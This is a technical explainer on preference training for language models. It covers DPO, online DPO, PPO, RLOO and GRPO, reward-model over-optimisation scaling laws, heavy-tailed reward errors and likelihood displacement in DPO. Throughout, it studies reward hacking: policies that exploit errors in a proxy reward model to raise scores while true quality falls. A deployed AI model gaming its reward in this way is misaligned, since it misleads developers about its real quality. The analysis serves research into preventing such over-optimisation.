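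Better data may matter more than the choice between these methods. Raheja and Pochhi cite a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues in which better preference data improved results by up to 8%, while replacing DPO with PPO added at most 2.5%. In Ahmadian and colleagues' tests, RLOO, which uses fresh samples, also had higher win rates than DPO, but its lead ranged from 2 to 11 points depending on the task and model.

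### Why sampling quality matters to DPO

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, worked out how one small DPO update changes a response's implicit reward. Apart from a factor for how strongly the weights affect that response,

change in r̂(y) ∝ p(y) · (w(y) − ŵ(y))

Here p(y) is how often y appears in the pairs, w(y) is its true win rate against the responses it is paired with, and ŵ(y) is the win rate predicted by the policy's implicit rewards. DPO raises a response that wins more often than the policy predicts. But if the response rarely appears in the pairs, the update is small even when the prediction is badly wrong.

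In the earlier example with three responses, the reference model writes C, the best one, only 5% of the time. Two random samples include C for about 10% of prompts, while 16 samples include it for 56%. Keeping the best and worst of 16 candidates therefore produces many more pairs that contain C. But if C is a bad response that the reward model overrates, the same procedure marks it as chosen for 56% of prompts.

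Kim and colleagues' theorem treats each response separately, so a response that never appears in the pairs doesn't change, whereas C did change in the earlier worked update.

Xu and colleagues also found that results depend on sampling in practice. They first trained a model on general instructions, then applied DPO with a safety dataset written by other models. Only 55.4% of the model's responses were safe. Supervised training on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised the figure to 71.8%. When they instead sampled new responses from this supervised model and had a reward model label them, the figure was 86.7% after one round of DPO and 99.7% after a second.

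Removing pairs with two unsafe responses from the fixed dataset raised safety from 71.8% to 80.8% and improved helpfulness. Also removing pairs with two safe responses raised safety to 95.8% but made the model much less helpful, presumably because the model had learned from those pairs which of two acceptable answers was better.

Theorists describe the problem in terms of coverage. Let μ be the distribution of responses in the dataset. Coverage is good if the average of π(y)/μ(y), over responses from the policy π, stays below some modest limit. The average is infinite if the policy can write a response that the dataset could never contain. Raheja and Pochhi summarise a result by Song and colleagues that offline methods such as DPO need good coverage of every policy that training could produce to guarantee finding the best one, while online reinforcement learning needs good coverage of only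 the best policy. The difference arises because an online KL penalty is calculated on the policy's own responses, so it can steer the policy away from text that the dataset doesn't cover.

Song and colleagues' hybrid method, HyPO, uses this idea by keeping the DPO loss on fixed pairs and adding a KL penalty measured on fresh samples. The policy has to generate text during training, but nobody has to label it, and the method needs no reward model.

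### Online DPO, round by round

Online or iterative DPO is a compromise between fixed pairs and fresh samples. The policy generates several responses per prompt, a reward model or another judge picks a chosen and a rejected one, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The updated policy generates the responses for the next round. If a round is long, generation and training can run as separate jobs, so the developer doesn't need to keep all the models in memory at once. The pairs are slightly out of date by the end of each round, but Tang and colleagues' light-shuffling result suggests that this does little harm.

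The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes such a process for a chat model from the Chinese company 01.AI. In an initial offline stage, the supervised model generated several responses per prompt at different temperatures. The developers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and discarded pairs with similar scores, whose order reward-model errors were most likely to reverse. In each of the two online rounds that followed, the latest model generated 16 candidates per prompt, and the reward model selected a pair for training.

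01.AI also computed the reference model's log-probabilities in advance and processed the prompt only once for both responses in a pair. The finished model ranked sixth on Chatbot Arena in October 2024, but the company published no scores from before and after the online rounds, so the effect of those rounds is unknown.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect of successive rounds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the first model with DPO on an existing dataset. For the second, they replaced the dataset's chosen responses with the reference model's best samples, as ranked by a reward model. For the third, they continued training the second model, using its own best samples as the chosen responses. The second model beat the first in 52.7% of comparisons, the third beat the second in 52.1%, and the third beat the first in 58.6%. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two results imply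 that the third model would beat the first in 54.8% of comparisons, so at least one of the measured rates probably contains some noise. If the true rate is between 54.8% and 58.6%, the improvement is real but modest.

Each round can also loosen the KL penalty. Xu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both made the latest policy the new reference model, so that the penalty measured only the distance covered in the current round. If each round reached its exact optimum with the same reward, then after T rounds

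π_T(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(T · r(y)/β)

where π_ref is the original reference model. T rounds at strength β therefore have the same effect as a single round at β/T. In the earlier table, four rounds at β = 1 would end at the optimum for β = 0.25, with nearly all the probability on C.

Kim and colleagues derived the same relationship for a simplified model that answers with a number, and proved that the model converges on the correct answer if the reward is exact. With a learned reward, repeated rounds converge on whatever the reward model scores highest, unless the developers retrain the reward model during training. Developers who update the reference model should therefore also measure KL divergence from the original model.

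### What released models use

*Olmo 3*, published in late 2025 by the Allen Institute for AI, gives an unusually complete account of a recent training process. The reasoning models went through supervised fine-tuning, then one pass of DPO over 200,000 fixed pairs, then reinforcement learning with a modified version of GRPO. The first 32-billion-parameter release came after 750 reinforcement-learning steps. The institute later continued the run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

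| | Supervised | After DPO | 750 RL steps | 2,300 RL steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO improved mathematics, programming and chat but slightly weakened instruction following. Reinforcement learning then improved instruction following and mathematics but gradually erased the whole gain in chat. The chat score fell by 9.5 points, which is too much to be noise alone, since repeated runs of this benchmark typically varied by about 1.2 points.

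The reinforcement-learning stage was only partly preference training. Programs checked the answers to mathematics, programming and instruction-following prompts, while a language model scored responses to the chat prompts, which were about a fifth of the total. The developers dropped the KL penalty and reported no over-optimisation, but the fall in the chat score is a reason for caution about dropping it when the reward is learned. They stopped at 2,300 steps because they ran out of compute, and believed more training could still improve performance.

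On a 7-billion-parameter development model, further supervised training on the chosen responses lowered the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same responses, paired with much weaker ones, raised it to 72.9. In another experiment, the supervised model scored 70.1. DPO alone raised the score to 72.7, reinforcement learning alone to 71.9, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning to 74.1. The scores in this second experiment come from single runs, so the difference between DPO and reinforcement learning is not reliable.

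Not all open reasoning models used this combination. *Olmo 3* notes that most recent projects of this kind had skipped preference training, and that SmolLM3 was an exception, using supervised training and DPO without reinforcement learning. But DPO on fixed pairs has stayed in use, for example in Instella-MoE in 2026.

### A decision table

The table assumes that the starting model has already had supervised fine-tuning.

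| Situation | Reasonable choice | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Good existing pairs and little compute | One pass of DPO | Whether the starting model is likely to write similar responses |
| Existing pairs look unlike the model's own responses | Supervised training on the chosen responses, then DPO; or new pairs sampled from the model | Whether quality drops on skills outside the pairs |
| A good reward model, but no system for continuous generation | Two or three rounds of online DPO | Total KL divergence from the original model |
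| A good reward model and ample compute for generation | RLOO with four responses per prompt | Quality according to a judge not used in training |
| A program can check the answers | DPO first, then GRPO or RLOO | Whether chat quality falls as the checked scores rise |
| A judge that can compare responses but not score them reliably | Online IPO with self-play | Whether the judge favours the response it sees first |
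| Strong evidence of cycles in people's preferences | Nash learning with a pairwise preference model | Win rates against several policies, not just the starting model |

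## How much optimisation a preference model can bear

How far a policy can usefully move from the reference model depends largely on the reward model that scores it. To study this, researchers need to measure the true quality of responses at many points in many training runs. Human judgements are too expensive for that, because the differences between runs are often small and each point takes many labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of human labellers.

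### The gold-model experiment

Researchers call the large reward model the gold model and treat its scores as the true reward. The gold model labels pairs of responses, and the researchers train a smaller proxy reward model on those labels. The optimiser uses only the proxy's scores. Because gold scores are easy to compute, the researchers can check at any point whether the true reward is still rising.

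Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold model and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The policy usually had 1.2 billion parameters. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs, always preferring the response with the higher gold score, and kept a tenth for testing. They shifted and scaled the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and one unit equalled one standard deviation.

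They optimised against the proxy with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n selection, which generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n changes no weights, but the responses it keeps follow a different distribution from the starting policy's. The KL divergence between the two distributions is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

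With both methods, the average gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The pattern is much noisier on a single question. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer, so the gold model makes mistakes too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

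The rise and fall also appears when the true reward is simply whether an answer is correct. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as n grew. DPO runs show a similar curve.

### Two scaling laws and their peaks

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

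reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · ln d)

best-of-n: gain = d · (a − b · d)

The coefficient a reflects how quickly the gold score rises at first, and b how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data, and had no theory to explain them. They settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope becomes infinite.

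To find the peak for reinforcement learning, we set the derivative of the gain, a − b · ln d − b, to zero. This gives ln d = a/b − 1, and therefore

KL at the peak = e^(2(a/b − 1)), gain at the peak = b · e^(a/b − 1)

The gain returns to zero when ln d = a/b, which is at a KL of e^(2a/b). This is always e² (about 7.4) times the KL at the peak.

For best-of-n, the derivative of the gain is a − 2b · d, so the gain peaks at a²/(4b) when the KL is a²/(4b²). It falls back to zero at four times that KL.

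Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.4 in a reinforcement-learning run. The true reward peaks at a KL of about 20 nats, with a gain of 1.79, and the gain falls back to zero at about 148 nats.

| KL in nats | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in true reward | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.71 | 1.79 | 1.66 | 1.11 | 0 |

The curve is flat around its peak. A run that stops at 5 nats gets 85% of the maximum gain, and one that overshoots to 40 nats gets 93%. Small errors in the KL budget therefore lose little of the gain, but an error of a factor of seven can lose all of it.

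The peak's position is very sensitive to b. If b drops from 0.4 to 0.3, the peak moves from 20 nats to 106 and the gain there rises from 1.79 to 3.09. Using a larger reward model has roughly this effect. Gao and colleagues could fit their reinforcement-learning runs for all reward model sizes with the same a and a value of b that fell smoothly as the reward model grew. A KL budget that suits one reward model may therefore be far too large or too small for another.

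### What moved the peak and what did not

More preference data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but a single pass over 8,000 different ones helped a lot. Larger proxies improved faster above the threshold but didn't reach it with noticeably less data. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be peculiar to their setup.

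The larger policy did not over-optimise sooner. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from training, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This result is only suggestive because it comes from just two policy sizes.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy in KL than best-of-n did before producing the same improvement, or the same damage. Best-of-n picks among responses that the starting policy already writes, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In PPO without a penalty, each update builds on the last, and KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak.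 KL is therefore a good scale for comparing runs of one method but a poor one for comparing different methods. The same limitation applies to some extent to Tang and colleagues' comparison of online and offline training at equal KL, although they used the same loss for both.

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a lower KL and raised the proxy score at any given KL, but it didn't measurably raise the gold score at a given KL. All the runs therefore followed the same gold curve and stopped at different points, so in this setup the penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping early. Gao and colleagues add that the result may depend heavily on their PPO settings, which were mostly defaults, so it is weak grounds for dropping the penalty elsewhere.

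Retraining the reward model does change the curve, at least on paper. Suppose that a run covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with fresh labels and a new reward model before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

d · (a − b · ln d + b · ln k)

In the example above, two rounds would increase the gain at 20 nats from 1.79 to 3.03 and move the peak to 80 nats, where the gain would be 3.59. The formula can't hold for many short rounds, because it relies on the law near d = 0, where the law is known to be wrong. Repeated rounds against an unchanged reward model, as in some kinds of online DPO, don't produce this additional gain.

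### How much gain a number of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for how the amount of preference data affects results. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model and tested it on larger language models.

In the simplified model, each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (not the logistic function σ of earlier formulas). A prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability p. The dataset holds M comparisons, chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompt to come. The starting policy knows nothing about rewards. For any policy with a KL budget of K nats, whatever method produced it,

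gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain twice, once by the KL budget and once by the data.

For the first bound, let R be the reward of the chosen response minus the overall mean. A standard inequality limits how much the average of any quantity can change between two distributions. For any positive number t, it gives

t · E[R under the new policy] ≤ K + ln E[e^(tR) under the starting policy]

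The starting policy picks responses without regard to reward, so R is normally distributed under that policy and the last term is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second bound holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average no more than 2pM of these suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one yields the mean reward on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected maximum of about 2pM normal draws, which for N draws is at most σ√(2 ln N). The extra 1 in the formula allows for choosing a response outside the data.

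Aouad and colleagues also proved that a suitable choice of comparisons comes within a factor of about √2 of this limit when K and M are large. The limit still holds when the labels contain Bradley–Terry noise.

The first part explains why true reward initially grows with d in Gao and colleagues' formulas, since d is √K. The second part implies that a KL budget much larger than ln(1 + 2pM) can't help. For 300,000 comparisons, this value is 13.3 nats if every response suits every prompt, and 6.4 nats if one in a thousand does. Nobody can measure p for a real language model, so the formula is more useful for showing how fast the budget grows with M than for setting a specific budget. It also assumes that training uses KL efficiently, but a PPO run can reach 13 nats and still be well short of what its data could support.

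For the test, the gold model was a Llama-based reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter chat model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, which made 300 separate pairs per prompt. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on datasets ranging from 600 comparisons (two prompts) to 300,000 (all 1,000 prompts). They then used each proxy for best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

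For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a linear function of √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The peaks clearly do not grow linearly with the amount of data. The evidence for √(ln M) over ln M is weaker, because ln M explained 99.0% and, with noisy labels, fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. Statistical tests did favour √(ln M) for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

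Under either formula, data has steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the dataset by 500 but raises √(ln M) by only about 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. Doubling the dataset to 600,000 would add less than 3%. Larger datasets in this experiment always had more prompts, so the experiment doesn't show what extra pairs for the same prompts would do. The fit also held with far fewer than the 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' proxies had needed, possibly because the Qwen3 models started with more knowledge.

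Aouad and colleagues tested selection and reweighting, and left policy training to future work. Their reweighting applies the exact solution of the penalised objective to the 8,192 responses sampled for each prompt. Neither method can produce a response outside the starting policy's samples or reach a KL divergence of more than about 9 nats from that policy. Policy-gradient training can do both. The law therefore reliably describes how slowly more data helps, but nobody has yet shown that it predicts where a PPO or RLOO run will peak.

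### Why an imperfect reward model need not produce a hump

Some errors in a proxy reward are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant doesn't change the difference in reward between any two responses.

Random error that has nothing to do with quality wastes effort but doesn't cause a decline either. Let the proxy reward be V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. The exact solution of the penalised objective multiplies each response's reference probability by

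exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β)

If X is independent of V, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V. The average true reward is then the same as with a perfect reward model at the same β, and it rises as β falls. The error only increases the KL. If V and X are normal with equal standard deviations, half of the KL comes from selecting for error, and the gain at a given KL is 71% of what a perfect reward model would achieve. Gao and colleagues derive a matching result for proxy scores, which is that in this case, on average, half of each point gained on the proxy is a gain in true reward.

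True reward therefore rises and then falls only if the reward model's errors depend on features of the response. Gao and colleagues suggest length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model can learn that longer is better without limit. Optimisation then pushes the policy towards answers so long that extra length stops improving them.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) worked out how true reward can rise and fall as optimisation increases under best-of-n and similar selection methods. They ranked the reference model's responses by proxy score and asked whether true reward goes up or down with the proxy score at each end of the ranking.

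| Among the lowest proxy scores, true reward | Among the highest, true reward | As optimisation increases, average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | improves throughout |
| rises | falls | improves, then gets worse |
| falls | rises | gets worse, then improves |
| falls | falls | gets worse from the start |

The earlier example in which the reward model overrated response C belongs in the second row. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies of 44 million parameters on labels from a larger gold model and also found the hump. Where a proxy's rewards were at odds with the gold model's throughout, the best policy was the reference model.

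Their theorem that average true reward has at most one turning point, for any bounded true reward, is too strong. Suppose that the half of responses with the lowest proxy scores are bad, the next 40% are good, the next 9% are bad and the top 1% are good. A single random response is good 41% of the time. This rises to 63% for the best of 4, falls to 29% for the best of 25 and rises again to 95% for the best of 300. The theorem and the table hold if true reward changes direction at most once along the ranking. That may be typical of real reward models, but a fall in quality doesn't by itself prove that all further optimisation would do harm.

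How performance changes with more optimisation also depends on how the optimiser uses the scores. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) adds a penalty that keeps best-of-n from choosing responses the reference model rarely produces, and proves that with this penalty, performance never falls as n grows.

### When a KL penalty cannot help

The argument that independent errors are harmless fails if huge errors are too common, because the average of exp(X/β) is then infinite and the penalised objective has no optimum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, without any gain in true reward.

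The condition is that the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. For example, it might shrink as a power law such as 1/x³ rather than as e^(−x).

The proof constructs the policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, while keeping relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. The average proxy reward rises by about c or more, because a share c/t of responses now scores above t. The KL divergence from the original policy is roughly (c/t) · ln(1/P), where P is the original probability of scoring above t. With heavy tails, ln(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. The next table gives the KL divergence when this construction adds at least 10 to the average proxy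 reward.

| Threshold t | New share of responses above t | KL if P = 1/t³ | KL if P = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the bottom row, 9,999 responses in 10,000 come from the reference model's ordinary output, so true quality has hardly changed. A KL penalty of any reasonable strength would still allow this policy. With light tails, the penalty works because extreme scores are so rare that reaching them requires a large KL divergence.

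Real reward models don't seem to be this bad. Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores that two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, gave to tens of thousands of texts. The distributions were mostly close to normal. The one ambiguous case used strings of random tokens, which no sensible policy would produce. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They couldn't search all possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

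If errors are light-tailed, and independent light-tailed errors cause no decline, then the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments must have another cause. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on quality: the features that earn undeserved reward also tend to make a response worse. Even an error that averages zero at every level of quality can stop progress. In one of their examples, the reward model scores every response correctly except those within one standard deviation of the mean true reward, where it makes large random errors. Almost all of the highest scores then go to these middling responses. Kwa and colleagues say that true reward falls back to the mean in the limit. By my calculation it approaches the top of the middling band instead, but either way it stays bounded however hard one optimises.

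A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure. IPO and Nash learning avoid it because they maximise win probabilities, which are bounded, but they are still vulnerable to ordinary over-optimisation.

### What unlimited comparisons would still leave out

The errors described so far come from limited data or a limited reward model. But even perfect comparisons don't show how much better the preferred response is. A policy that can't give the best possible response to every prompt has to trade some prompts off against others, and the right trade-off depends on the size of each improvement.

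Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, describe a model that has three ways of answering but can't tell three questions apart, so it has to answer them all the same way. The table adds numbers to their example to show how useful each answer is.

| | Style A | Style B | Style C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
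| Question 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |

Style C is the most useful overall, but A beats both B and C on two questions out of three. A reward model fitted to these comparisons gives A the highest score, and A is also the Nash equilibrium. If C were worth only 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, every comparison would come out the same, but A would be the best choice. A method that uses only comparisons therefore can't choose the best style in both cases, however many comparisons it has.

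*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves more generally that no algorithm that uses only comparisons always finds the model its developer would prefer. In its example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error and another improves the style of two other answers, so the second wins on two prompts out of three. Zhao and colleagues show that for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there is some objective for which the best reachable model is better than the one the algorithm finds, by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies the pretrained model has learned. This is a worst-case result, so it gives little information about a typical objective.

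Noise in the labels can show how strong a preference is only if the link between noise and importance is known and the same everywhere. Under Bradley–Terry, a higher win rate means a wider gap in scores. But Whitfill and Slocum argue that people would notice an obvious spelling mistake about as reliably as dangerous medical advice, so both corrections would win nearly every time. Each pair also usually has only one label, which gives no win rate to learn from.

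It also assumes that the labels come from people with the same preferences. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, instead assume that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model and provides one comparison. They ask how much average usefulness a method can lose in the worst case, given unlimited data. If people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 73% of cases, then for some populations no method can guarantee more than 92% of the best achievable average. If people choose the better answer 99.3% of the time, the figure drops to 39%. More consistent labellers make the problem worse because their choices reveal less about how much they care.

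Nash learning comes close to this limit, even with a KL constraint. Reward-model training and DPO can lose about twice as much without the constraint, and far more with it. This is a better theoretical argument for Nash learning than the one from preference cycles, because it depends only on people having different preferences. But it is also a result about the worst-case population, and Gölz and colleagues assume that each method finds its exact optimum.

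A few direct scores can recover much of the loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps the loss within a constant factor, and the number of scores it needs grows only with the squared logarithm of the number of strategies. Whitfill and Slocum tried a practical version, in which five labellers stated how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. They collected more than 25,000 judgements, and the labellers reported that each took only 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. When predicting held-out amounts, a DPO-style model trained on the stated amounts had 56% less squared error than one trained on the comparisons alone. Part of this advantage may come from having learned the scale used to test both models. Whitfill and Slocum also report better results on Arena-Hard.

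## Why DPO runs decline

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, quality fell because training exploited errors in a separate reward model. DPO runs also improve and then get worse, although DPO has no such model and only fits a fixed set of labelled pairs. One might expect overfitting from this kind of training, but some runs get worse before they have gone through the data once.

### The hump without a reward model

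Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, ran the most systematic test. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

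With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When β was small, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass, or about 180 updates, and the KL divergence kept rising afterwards. The learning rate was still warming up for the first 150 updates, so these runs were past their peak soon after it reached its full value. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because each run had only a few checkpoints. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% is also uncertain by about 6 points either way. But the rise and fall is unlikely to be due to chance, because it appeared across losses and model sizes, and again with a Gemma 2 model on dialogue data.

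Gao's scaling law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well as Gao's law, so the data are better evidence that win rates rise and then fall as the KL divergence grows than that they follow Gao's formula.

IPO, whose loss sets a finite target for each margin, reached lower KL divergences than DPO at the same β and declined less. Larger models also declined less. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference model and began to decline almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues had found that the size of the reward model affected where the peak came, but the size of the policy had almost no effect. In DPO the policy's own probabilities serve as the reward model, so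 a larger policy is also a larger reward model, which may explain why policy size mattered here.

More recent experiments show the same decline in larger models. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and one of 34 billion on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from many models, rated by GPT-4. Every DPO run improved for the first few passes and then dropped sharply. They trained small add-on weights called adapters and used β = 0.1, so how many passes a run can take before it declines depends on the setup.

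In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), Pipano, Sabach and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries at β = 0.01. The table gives the trained model's win rate against its starting model, and the results for two modified losses discussed below.

| Passes over the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
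| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

This decline is hard to see in the usual training curves. In Rafailov and colleagues' runs, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs predicted the win rate for DPO or SLiC. For IPO, accuracy and win rate were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both. Barla and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher held-out loss often had better win rates, so stopping at the lowest loss picked the wrong checkpoint. Mahadik and colleagues also found that held-out loss is a poor guide to the best settings.

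A developer can monitor the quality of responses during training by pausing at a checkpoint, generating a few hundred responses and having a judge compare them. Barla and colleagues drew their own curves this way, yet they conclude that early stopping can't solve the problem because nobody can monitor quality during training. That conclusion is too strong, since their evidence counts only against using the loss to decide when to stop.

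### What the pairs leave undetermined

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two implicit rewards in each pair, and no term in it measures the KL divergence.

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with three possible responses. One labeller prefers y1 to y2, another prefers y2 to y1, and nobody rates y3. The loss is lowest when the margin between y1 and y2 is zero. The next table adds a reference model that writes y3 10% of the time.

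| | y1 | y2 | y3 | Average loss | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Second policy | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0.69 | 1.76 nats |
| Third policy | 0.05% | 0.05% | 99.9% | 0.69 | 2.29 nats |

All three policies minimise the DPO loss, although the third almost always writes a response that nobody rated.

The contradiction between the labels only gives the loss a minimum at a finite margin. Whatever the labels, lowering the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, and the probability they lose must go to unrated responses.

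Rafailov and colleagues explain the general case with linear algebra. Each preference pair is a row with +1 for the chosen response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for every other possible response. Stacking the rows gives a matrix with one column for every possible prompt and response. Even a large dataset has perhaps a few hundred thousand rows, and there are vastly more columns than rows. The log-probabilities can therefore change in countless ways without altering any margin, and some of these changes favour text unlike anything in the data.

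The loss doesn't determine which of these policies training reaches, so the result depends on the network and the path that training takes. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with 27 possible three-step sequences. They first trained a small recurrent network on three of the sequences, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC to a single preference between two of them. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, usually to just a few of them. Repeating the DPO run gave different results, as expected if many solutions fit equally well.

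A separately trained reward model has the same gaps in its data and can also overrate unfamiliar text. But policy-gradient training restrains the policy with an online KL penalty, which DPO lacks.

Rafailov and colleagues also suggest a token-level explanation. We can read the model's score for each next token as an estimate of the reward still to come. The value of a half-written response then depends on the scores of all possible next tokens, most of which never follow that text in the data. When β is small, the highest score dominates this value, so one overrated token can distort it. In this sense, DPO relies on a reward model's estimates for unseen text, even though it generates none. This explanation fits the early peaks at small β, but so does the simpler one that a small β lets the policy move further. No experiment has yet distinguished between them.

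### How a chosen response loses probability

The DPO loss doesn't limit likelihood displacement, the fall in the chosen response's probability. Suppose β = 0.1, and the log-probability of the rejected response falls by 25 while that of the chosen response falls by 5. The margin grows by 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13, but the chosen response keeps only e^(−5), or 0.7%, of its former probability. Any other changes that raise the chosen response's log-probability by 20 relative to the rejected response's would give the same loss.

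| Change in log-probability of chosen | Change for rejected | Loss | Probability of chosen compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | −15 | 0.13 | 148 times as high |
| 0 | −20 | 0.13 | The same |
| −5 | −25 | 0.13 | 0.7% |
| −12 | −32 | 0.13 | 0.0006% |

Log-probabilities can fall a long way during training. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on 5,000 dialogue pairs for five or six passes. On average, the log-probability fell by 11.9 for chosen responses and by 26.4 for rejected ones. It fell by about as much for unrelated responses, while the log-probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.9.

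The reason is how a language model turns logits into probabilities. A gradient step that makes one token less likely lowers that token's logit and raises the logit of every other token in proportion to that other token's current probability. The table shows how one large step affects four possible next tokens.

| Next token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
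| A | 60% | 68.0% | 43.8% |
| B | 30% | 25.2% | 44.1% |
| C | 9.9% | 6.8% | 11.9% |
| D | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

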